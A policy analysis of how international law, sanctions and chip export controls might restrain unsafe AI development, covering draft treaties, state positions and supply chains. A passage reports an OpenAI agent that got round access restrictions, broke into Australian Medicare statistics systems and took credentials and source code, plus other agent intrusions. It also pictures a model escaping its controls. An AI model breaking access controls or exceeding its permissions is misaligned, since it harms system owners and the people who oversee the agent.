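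Governments disagree about a similar question, whether states are obliged to exercise due diligence over cyber operations. Coco and Dias note that Finland, France and the Netherlands have said they are. Britain said in 2021 that there was not enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule of due diligence for cyberspace, and Israel and New Zealand have expressed similar doubts. Mondaq's *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence And The Law Of State Responsibility* finds that many of the duties states might owe in new fields of technology remain uncertain.

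The objection is weaker when a government knows about a specific danger. If it learns that an AI agent on its territory is attacking a foreign hospital and does nothing, its position is close to Albania's. A general duty to test models before training or release has much less support, because the Court's rulings on advance assessment all concern the environment.

### When a company's act becomes the state's problem

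A company's act is not normally an act of the state where it is based. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), a state answers for its own organs, for bodies that exercise governmental authority, and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It also answers for private conduct that it adopts as its own. According to the commentaries, owning a company does not by itself make a state responsible for what the company does.

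The International Court of Justice has set a high standard for showing that a state controlled a group's actions. In 2007 it found that Serbia was not responsible for committing the genocide at Srebrenica, because the Bosnian Serb forces who carried it out had not acted on Serbia's instructions or under its effective control. But it found Serbia responsible for failing to try to prevent the genocide. By the same reasoning, a government that funds an AI laboratory or buys its products is not automatically responsible for what the laboratory's agents do, but it may be responsible for failing to supervise the laboratory. In its climate opinion, the Court likewise said that a state may be responsible for not regulating its companies' emissions.

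Attribution is simpler if the government runs the agent itself. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, points out that a state is responsible for the actions of its organs even when they exceed their instructions. He argues that a state which uses AI in cyber operations should also be responsible for harm it could reasonably have foreseen. On that view, if an intelligence service's badly tested agent attacked a foreign bank, the service could not excuse the attack by saying that nobody had ordered it.

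States can also agree to stricter rules. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, each party is responsible for its country's space activities, including those of private companies. No treaty makes states responsible for their countries' AI activities in this way.

### Acting before the disaster

Countermeasures must respond to a breach that has already occurred, so a coalition cannot take them merely because it expects a catastrophe. Whether a careless state is already in breach depends on its duty. If it had to prevent a particular event, the breach occurs when the event does, under the Commission's articles on state responsibility. In the Srebrenica case, the Court likewise said that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. If the state had to carry out an assessment first, it breaches that duty by letting the activity begin without one, as Costa Rica did.

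The Commission's experts disagreed about carelessness that has not yet caused harm. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, recalls that Robert Quentin-Baxter, who first led the work, thought failing to take the required steps should not in itself give other states a right of action. His successor, Julio Barbosa, dropped the sentence saying so but would have allowed redress only after harm had resulted.

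The climate opinion supports earlier action. The Court said that a state commits a wrongful act if it does not exercise due diligence to prevent significant environmental harm. Frédéric Sourgens, an American energy lawyer, describes this passage as central to the Court's analysis of responsibility. A coalition could use the same reasoning against a government that neglects AI safety, but it would first have to persuade others that the duty covers AI.

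A coalition that cannot prove a breach might plead necessity instead. Under Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, necessity can excuse a state for breaking an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of the state to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community. A state also cannot rely on necessity if it contributed to the danger.

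The Commission's example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967 and leaked oil. Britain bombed the wreck after other methods had failed, and no government protested. The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that it had stopped work on the Danube dams to avoid an ecological disaster. The judges accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but found the dangers too uncertain and said Hungary had other ways to deal with them. They added that even a distant peril can be imminent if it is already certain and inevitable.

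Few predictions about AI are that certain. The Commission accepts some uncertainty if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. A model that had repeatedly escaped its controls and was trying to disable power grids might meet that standard. It would be much harder to meet for an unfinished model if experts disagreed about what it would do.

The other conditions for necessity are also hard to meet. Freezing the target's reserves would not be the only way to respond if the coalition could lawfully refuse to sell chips. Sanctions that only slowed the programme might not protect anyone. Members that had supplied the project or trained similar models might have contributed to the danger. Necessity would therefore be a more convincing excuse for cutting a network connection while a rogue agent was spreading than for a year of trade sanctions. Even then, the coalition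 might have to compensate the target for its losses.

### Three scenarios

The table separates states that the breach has injured from those that can claim only a general interest in the rules.

| Scenario | Has the target broken a duty? | Open to an injured state | Open to other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state permits large training runs without testing | Uncertain | Before any harm, there is probably no injured state | Retorsion |
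| A company's AI agent enters another government's system | Only if its home state failed to take reasonable care | Retorsion, and proportionate countermeasures if there was a breach | Retorsion |
| A treaty party exceeds an agreed training limit | Yes | Retorsion, countermeasures and any penalties in the treaty | Retorsion |

**Training without tests.** The coalition's best argument in the first scenario is that the government should have assessed the risk before letting the companies begin. The government would reply that the duty to assess concerns the environment and that nobody has been harmed. It might add that the coalition's own members leave testing to their companies. The last point matters because due diligence means taking reasonably available measures. A rich state with many AI specialists can do more than a poor one, but it is hard to call a government careless for not requiring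 a test that hardly any other government requires.

Coalition members could still use retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts), such as ending research cooperation, and could refuse export licences for chips where trade law allows it. To justify a measure that breaks their own obligations, they would need to establish three disputed points: that the safety duty exists, that it is owed to them, and that uninjured states may take countermeasures.

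On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model researching medicine spending ran into access restrictions on an Australian government website. It broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, accessed three other government systems. Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* reports that the model retrieved source code, credentials and aggregate health statistics, and wrote files to the system. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model accessed personal medical records.

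OpenAI discovered the intrusion around 11 August and notified the Australian agency on 10 September (Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*). Australia's deputy prime minister called the incident "relatively minor" but unacceptable. The company said its models had taken actions it did not intend.

In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem asks whether a state can violate another's sovereignty without meaning to. She imagines a government's defensive AI system launching an operation abroad without its operators' knowledge. She cites a test under which a state violates sovereignty if it infringes another's territorial integrity or interferes with inherently governmental functions. Breaking into a statistics portal might not meet that test, and governments still disagree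 about whether sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace.

In the Australian case the agent belonged to a company, so its acts were not automatically those of the United States. Australia would have to show that the American government knew or should have known of the danger and failed to act. That would be difficult for the June intrusion, since OpenAI seems to have learned of it only in August. It would be easier for a later incident. OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and by September newspapers had also reported that others had hijacked a German website that spring. A government that did nothing after these reports would struggle to argue that the next intrusion was unforeseeable.

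Even without proving a breach, Australia may stop buying OpenAI's products or limit voluntary cooperation with the United States. If it could prove a breach by the United States, it could also suspend an obligation it owes that country until Washington improved its supervision and repaired the damage. The suspension would have to be proportionate to the injury, which was small. Japan or Canada could support Australia with unfriendly but lawful measures. They would have no clear right to take countermeasures, because the breach would concern only Australia unless a wider duty on AI safety emerged.

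Action against the company may be more useful to Australia than a dispute with its ally. Edison reports that the government is considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, with legislation expected in 2027. The lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age that a prosecutor would currently have to prove intention or knowledge by a person or company, because an AI agent can legally have neither. Civil claims have problems too. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that liability rules tied to one country's territory work badly when the developer, the user and the victim are in different countries.

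**Breaking a training limit.** In the third scenario, twenty states agree by treaty to keep all training in their territory below a fixed amount of computation, and one of them lets a company exceed it. That state breaches the treaty as soon as the company exceeds the limit, even if no accident follows. If each party has promised that nobody on its territory will exceed the limit, the others need not show that the company acted for the state or that the government was careless.

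The other nineteen states could probably all claim to be injured, as the parties to a disarmament treaty can when one of them rearms. They could then freeze assets or suspend landing rights as countermeasures, subject to the usual limits and to any dispute procedure in the treaty. The treaty might also set its own penalties, such as an end to chip sales, and could require the parties to use those first.

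Under the law of treaties, when a serious breach radically changes every party's position, each party may also suspend the treaty for itself. This remedy would be dangerous here because, if several states used it, they could all start training above the limit and begin the race they had agreed to avoid.

States outside the treaty may use retorsion against the violator, but would need another legal ground for countermeasures. The treaty also gives its parties no claim against a non-party that trains a larger model, or against a party that lawfully withdraws before training one.

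## What sanctions have been proposed against unsafe AI development, and who might join?

Researchers have drafted several agreements that would limit how countries develop AI and use trade bans and sanctions to restrain states that break the limits or never accept them. The drafts differ mainly in who would lead. In 2023 a group of academics suggested that a new international organisation certify countries. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead. Another group designed a coalition of middle powers that could begin without either country.

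### Certifying countries

Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed a certification scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would set safety standards and check whether each government enforces them on its own developers. Participating states would refuse goods from uncertified countries if AI played a part in making them, and would stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to those countries.

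Civil aviation already works in a similar way. The United States restricts flights by airlines whose home governments do not enforce international safety standards, no matter how careful the airline itself is.

Certification applies the same test to every country, which would help defend it under trade law. The import ban is the weak part, because AI may now have helped design or market almost any product, and customs officers could not identify such goods, just as they could not identify goods made with CFCs. A ban on AI services alone would be easier to apply. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a government could escape it by moving a dangerous project into its defence ministry.

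### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

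Members would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* adds a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the further training of an existing model.

These limits are well below what developers already use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the permitted amount, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

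Members would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. At typical speeds, 16 of these chips would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations, so the owner of a small cluster could not easily break the main limit.

A cap on computation would lose its effect over time, because better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. The draft therefore also bans some research, but a breach of that ban would be much harder to prove. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they would depend on interviews, informers and intelligence to show that a laboratory had worked on a forbidden algorithm.

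**Trade with outsiders.** Under Article VI, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to anyone outside the agreement. This would apply even to outsiders not accused of anything, as in the ozone and chemical weapons treaties. According to the commentary, members could also stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. In a later post on states that stay out, MIRI also suggests banning imports of their AI services. States that join would get access to the coalition's computing clusters, and poorer members would receive technical help and pay less.

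Article XI of the draft covers suspected violations by a member. The accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the complaint remains unresolved, an Executive Council decides whether there was a violation. It may then require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or "call for sanctions". Scher and colleagues took the power to call for sanctions from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which members can only recommend them. The draft does not commit members to imposing sanctions.

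The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which would act by consensus. Either could therefore block a finding against itself, as it can in the UN Security Council.

Article XII lets a single member act despite that veto. If there is credible evidence that any state is developing superintelligence, or is about to, any member may take "Protective Actions" that are necessary and proportionate. The member should normally try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first. Other members promise not to answer a measured Protective Action with reprisals or sanctions. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards.

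This article is unclear about whether sanctions are Protective Actions. The text treats them as a step before Protective Actions, while the commentary counts them as Protective Actions. This matters because the promise not to retaliate covers only Protective Actions. If France froze American assets over a secret training run, the United States could argue that the promise did not apply and freeze French assets in return.

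The coalition could cite a member's consent to these articles to justify sanctions against it, but it would need another legal ground to sanction an outsider. The precedents in the commentary offer little help here, because the commentary cites sanctions on Iran and North Korea that the Security Council ordered. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a related text on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on the subject, and its drafters say they are not well versed in international law.

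A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice, compared with three under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it would have to disable or hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still be subject to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go further than any they could readily find in earlier treaties.

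A government that left the agreement to race ahead on AI would be unlikely to dismantle its data centres during the notice period. The drafters mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. These would make leaving harder, but would also give rivals power over a country's data centres from the day it joined.

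### Starting without the superpowers

The middle-power proposal is for states that cannot win a race to superintelligence or make the leaders stop. It predicts that such states will otherwise ally themselves with the United States or China and hope that the winner respects their independence. The proposal would combine a verification system like MIRI's with pressure on states that refuse to join it.

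The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. Until then no member would have to give up any trade, so a government could sign early without facing American or Chinese anger almost alone. Climate treaties have used the same kind of threshold. The Paris Agreement, for example, took effect only after 55 parties with 55 per cent of the world's emissions had joined.

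Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. They would also agree in advance on a list of dangerous kinds of AI research, each with a penalty. As an outsider's research moved up the list, all members would jointly tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally cut off all economic relations. The drafters hope that fixed penalties would let a target know what to expect, and that acting together would spread any retaliation across the group.

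Research on past sanctions gives this design some support, since it suggests that coalitions do better when an institution fixes their demands beforehand. But if a fixed schedule turned out to list the wrong research, members would have to choose between punishing something harmless and ignoring their own rules.

The drafters expect each new member to make staying out more expensive, which would draw in more members. Eventually one superpower might join in order to isolate the other. They admit that this depends on timing, because a government that believed superintelligence was close might accept almost any economic loss to build it first.

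Both the middle-power and MIRI drafts also claim a right to use force in self-defence against a sufficiently dangerous AI project. This claim is legally contested because Article 51 of the UN Charter refers to self-defence if "an armed attack occurs", and many states reject pre-emptive force.

### How the three schemes compare

| | Certification (2023) | MIRI draft | Middle-power proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
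| What triggers penalties | A country fails to enforce the standards | Staying outside, for chip sales; a violation or work towards superintelligence, for sanctions | Staying outside, for trade limits; listed kinds of research, for sanctions |
| Who decides | A new organisation certifies; states apply the trade bans | The United States and China by consensus, though one member may act alone | Members, following an agreed schedule |
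| How members share the burden | Each state applies the bans to its own trade | Rich members pay more; poorer ones get technical help | All act together, to spread retaliation |
| Leaving | The country would lose the benefits of certification | Twelve months' notice, and disabling of large chip clusters | Drafters have suggested heavy penalties for defectors |
| Permanent members of the Security Council | Same test as other countries | The United States and China lead; others may join them | Need not join at the start, and may be targets |

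The certification scheme and the middle-power proposal could both, in principle, penalise the United States or China. The MIRI draft gives those two states control in order to win their participation. That is a reasonable bargain if they want the halt, since they could enforce it on nearly everyone else, but it offers other members little protection if either changes its mind.

### Objections and replies

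Scher and colleagues concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. MIRI argues that governments often find the political will suddenly, for instance after a near miss. It also suggests that the two governments first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then tell each other about their largest training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

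MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as Britain and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. It notes that the United States spent more than 40 per cent of its national income on the Second World War at the peak. But it accepts that a reader could object that the threat from AI is not clear, external or possible to defeat. The objection is strong, because Germany had attacked both Britain and the Soviet Union by the time they became allies, whereas the proposed allies against AI are themselves building the technology that is supposed to threaten them.

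Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that plans for an international AI agency or monopoly face some of the obstacles that prevented international control of atomic energy. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority was in control, but insisted that no state could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto, and wanted the Americans to disarm before inspections began. The paper also raises the question of whether states would accept the monitoring that a halt on AI requires, and suggests that it may be more feasible to steer development towards technologies that favour defenders.

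**The superpowers would retaliate.** This matters most for a coalition of middle powers. One critic argued that members could agree to share the costs of retaliation, but that the United States would pressure them one at a time and make leaving early attractive. One of the proposal's drafters accepted the point and said the first version had not dealt with it. He suggested very heavy penalties for defectors, but thought governments would ultimately have to be convinced of the danger.

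The 1980 grain embargo supports the critic's argument. Argentina abandoned it as soon as the Soviet Union offered a better price, and the United States could offer or withdraw much more than the Soviet Union did. Many middle powers depend on the United States for defence as well as trade. Heavy penalties might hold a coalition together once it existed, but they would also make governments more reluctant to join.

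**The MIRI draft would keep the current leaders ahead.** Companies could keep running their existing models, some of which took more than ten times as much computation to train as the draft would allow for any new model. A country without such a model could not train an equivalent and would have to buy access from the current leaders. It would also have no vote on the Executive Council unless the United States and China gave it one.

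Scher and colleagues reply that the council reflects who already holds power over AI, and that a small body can react faster. They also think the alternative is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. MIRI's offer of shared computing clusters partly addresses the complaint, but a state that relied on it would depend on the goodwill of the two governments it was worried about.

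**The danger may not be real.** These burdens are hard to justify if superintelligence is far off or easy to control. Scher and colleagues do not claim that experts agree on the danger, but they cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. They argue that even a 10 per cent risk of extinction would be unacceptable, and that a halt would also reduce other dangers, including mass unemployment and engineered pandemics.

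The argument is sound for a government that accepts the 10 per cent figure, but weaker for one that thinks the true figure is a hundred times smaller or expects rivals to cheat during a halt. This disagreement matters more with sanctions, because the coalition would be imposing its own estimate of the risk on a state that rejects it. A survey of researchers' opinions would also fall well short of the legal tests for necessity or a trade emergency.

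### Where governments stand

The United States opposes international control of AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a 40-member scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI (United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The following February, the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence (AP, 2026). She did offer to work with like-minded countries to encourage AI development.

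At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, the American representative again rejected global governance of AI. China's representative, Fu Cong, called for limits and close cooperation on safety, and accused unnamed major powers of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly. President Trump told the UN that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else and intended to stay there, according to the Russian news site CNews.

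China calls for AI rules to be made through the UN but opposes unilateral coercive measures. A coalition could therefore hope for Chinese support for a treaty limiting AI, but should expect China to oppose sanctions on violators without the Security Council's approval.

In September 2026 the leaders of some twenty states and the European Commission called for more international oversight of AI than the United States will accept. They did not propose sanctions, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would join an embargo. A government can support inspections in general and still refuse to give up trade with the United States or China to enforce them.

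The states that want international rules also disagree among themselves. In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports 42. The draft supports the scientific panel and the global dialogue, and does not cover military AI. It warns against letting a few companies and states monopolise the technology and calls for wider access for developing countries. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

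India, Brazil, China and Mexico voted for the draft. The United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland opposed it. Many of the objections had little to do with AI safety. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural, and the EU said the text was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before talks on that process had started. America's allies in Europe and Asia had supported the scientific panel itself in February.

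The vote still gives some idea of how hard it would be to agree on sanctions. The draft penalised nobody, but it won only 58 per cent of the votes cast for or against, less than the two-thirds needed to recommend sanctions on peace and security grounds.

### Could willing states reach the 20 per cent test?

A fifth of the world's output is about $23 trillion a year, and a fifth of its population is about 1.65 billion people. The table compares several possible coalitions against these thresholds, using approximate figures for 2025 with output at market exchange rates. None of the groups has said it would join.

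| Group | Share of output | Share of population | Meets the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU | 18% | 5% | No |
| The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| The second group with Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan | 34% | 21% | Yes |

How far the September signatories fall short depends on how one counts the European Commission. It cannot commit the EU's member states to a treaty on its own, so strictly its signature adds nothing. If it is counted as bringing in all 27 members, the group would need only two more percentage points of world output, which Britain could supply alone, but it would still need about 1.2 billion more people. Without India or China, reaching that population would require several of the largest developing countries, so a group of twenty mostly rich states would fail.

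Passing the test would not give a coalition much power over its main targets. The United States produces about 26 per cent of world output, and China about 17 per cent. A coalition that barely qualified would have a smaller economy than the United States. By comparison, the states that sanctioned Russia produced close to 60 per cent of world output, and Russia only about 2 per cent. A small group might have influence beyond its economic size if it included the countries that make advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

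The population requirement would put India in a strong bargaining position. Russia had similar leverage over the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which could not take effect without Russia once the United States refused to ratify it. Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. India voted for the November draft, which called for wider access to AI, so it might ask for guaranteed supplies of chips and computing power before agreeing to help deny them to others.

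## Could a coalition cut off a state's supply of AI chips and services?

Companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control nearly every step in making the most advanced AI chips. If all five governments acted together, they could deny China almost all new chips of this kind, which the United States has been trying to achieve since 2022. To deny them to the United States, the other four would have to act against the country they rely on for defence.

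### Who makes what

American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, makes almost all the processors in a couple of plants, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft agreement on superintelligence. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Japanese firms supply other chipmaking machines and most of the light-sensitive chemicals.

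Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron dominate that market.

A country can also use chips it does not own by renting time on them over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about three-fifths of the world cloud computing market, and smaller firms rent out Nvidia chips from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. China's strength is in raw materials, including gallium and rare earths.

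| Coalition | What it could deny China | What it could deny the United States |
|---|---|---|
| All five chip-producing economies | New advanced chips, memory, chipmaking machines, large rentals abroad | Not applicable |
| Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Most new chips, memory and EUV machines | Most new chips, much of the memory, EUV machines |
| The EU, Britain and Canada | EUV machines and their maintenance | EUV machines and their maintenance |
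| China alone | Not applicable | Gallium, rare earths, graphite |

If a European coalition withheld lithography machines, the effect on the United States would be slow. Factories would be limited in how many chips they could make in later years, but American companies could go on buying chips from Taiwan. Only Taiwan could stop most new deliveries at once. TSMC has also made advanced Nvidia chips in Arizona since 2025, though on a much smaller scale than in Taiwan.

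The United States would also keep the chips it already has, which would work for years. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the country hosted about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters the group could identify, and China about 15 per cent. Washington could also retaliate, because ASML's EUV machines use a light source made in San Diego and Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States. An embargo on American AI is therefore technically possible but politically very unlikely.

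### Bringing in the Netherlands and Japan

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. American equipment makers stood to lose business to Dutch and Japanese rivals, so Washington pressed both governments to follow. Under earlier American pressure, the Netherlands had already kept ASML from shipping extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China. In January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments privately agreed to new restrictions. In rules that did not name China, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them in September for some lithography machines less advanced than EUV.

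Chinese chipmakers used the delay to stock up. Their share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. A coalition that negotiated an embargo over several months would give its target the same opportunity.

Washington could also threaten to use its foreign direct product rule against Dutch and Japanese equipment. When it widened that rule in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan. Dutch and Japanese controls still don't fully match American policy. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) mentions Senate proposals to compel the Netherlands and Japan to adopt the same restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

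### Smuggled chips and rented chips

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about the trade. American prosecutors have brought several cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over exports and attempted exports of Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million.

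Enforcement can be slow. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Washington put the company on its trade blacklist only in November 2026, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

Renting remote access to chips has given China more computing power than smuggling them, and it was legal until recently. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that remote access supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power. Before the United States changed its rules, the institute forecast that remote access would supply nearly a third by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 per cent (The Business Times' *US chip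 curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026)).

Rented chips may matter more to leading developers than these shares suggest. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on social media that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The claim does not establish where the chips were.

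Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required companies to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

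The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The United States did not need their agreement because it used its control over Nvidia's exports. It has said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Nvidia told the four Asian countries that it would not deliver advanced chips, though it was unclear whether the halt was temporary (Infostart's *Jensen Huang bőrdzsekije újra fénylik, de az Nvidia mozgástere egyre szűkül* (2026)).

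Chinese companies still have ways round the rule. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the threshold applies to one data centre or several linked ones, so a Chinese company might rent smaller amounts of computing from unconnected operators. Computing for recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for users, is exempt. Chinese companies may also keep renting from data centres inside the United States, though the government can monitor them more easily there.

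A chip embargo may cost Nvidia little, although most embargoes cost the sender trade. The investment bank Jefferies forecast a loss of $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, but Nvidia expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for its chips (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). The losses may instead fall on Malaysia and its neighbours, where investors have spent billions of dollars on data centres for Chinese clients. To keep these countries' cooperation, a coalition would probably have to offer them other customers or compensation.

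### Chips the United States sold and China refused

American policy on direct sales has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed the decision three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200.

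The January 2026 rule on H200 exports capped shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers for domestic use and required a laboratory in the United States to test the chips. The US government collected a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country. By the end of May, it had approved the shipment of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies.

Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). China was restricting imports of the H200 to make its technology companies use domestic processors. Around 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, although several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved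 H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended in October, then said on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping.

These reversals would make it harder for the United States to lead a coalition. Research on sanctions suggests that partners cooperate more when the leading state visibly accepts losses, but the United States reopened its own chip sales and taxed them. Trump has since suggested that Blackwell chips might be sold to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

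China's refusal of the H200 suggests that it expects to replace American chips eventually, but its substitutes are still limited. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI processors, and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes them without EUV machines, which raises costs and the share of faulty chips. SMIC is also short of capacity. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

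The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their chips made abroad. They could previously rely on independent packaging firms to confirm that a design fell outside American limits. TSMC now halts some orders that use its 16-nanometre or finer processes unless the customer has an American licence. Most Chinese designers will have to use its older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). The Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had also suspended some deliveries of smartphone chips (Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*). A coalition worried only about AI would want to license smartphone chips quickly, since delays give Chinese companies another reason to find a domestic supplier.

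### China's mineral restrictions

China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It also refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles.

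In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, in retaliation for wider American chip controls. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. A shortage of magnets stopped production at a Ford factory in Chicago for a week that May. In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, which for the first time covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the United States had long used this method for semiconductors.

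Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in South Korea later that month, and China suspended the October controls and the ban on the three metals for a year. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which the United States held off on new technology restrictions and China allowed mineral exports. The United States issued the November 2026 rule three days before the two leaders met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*).

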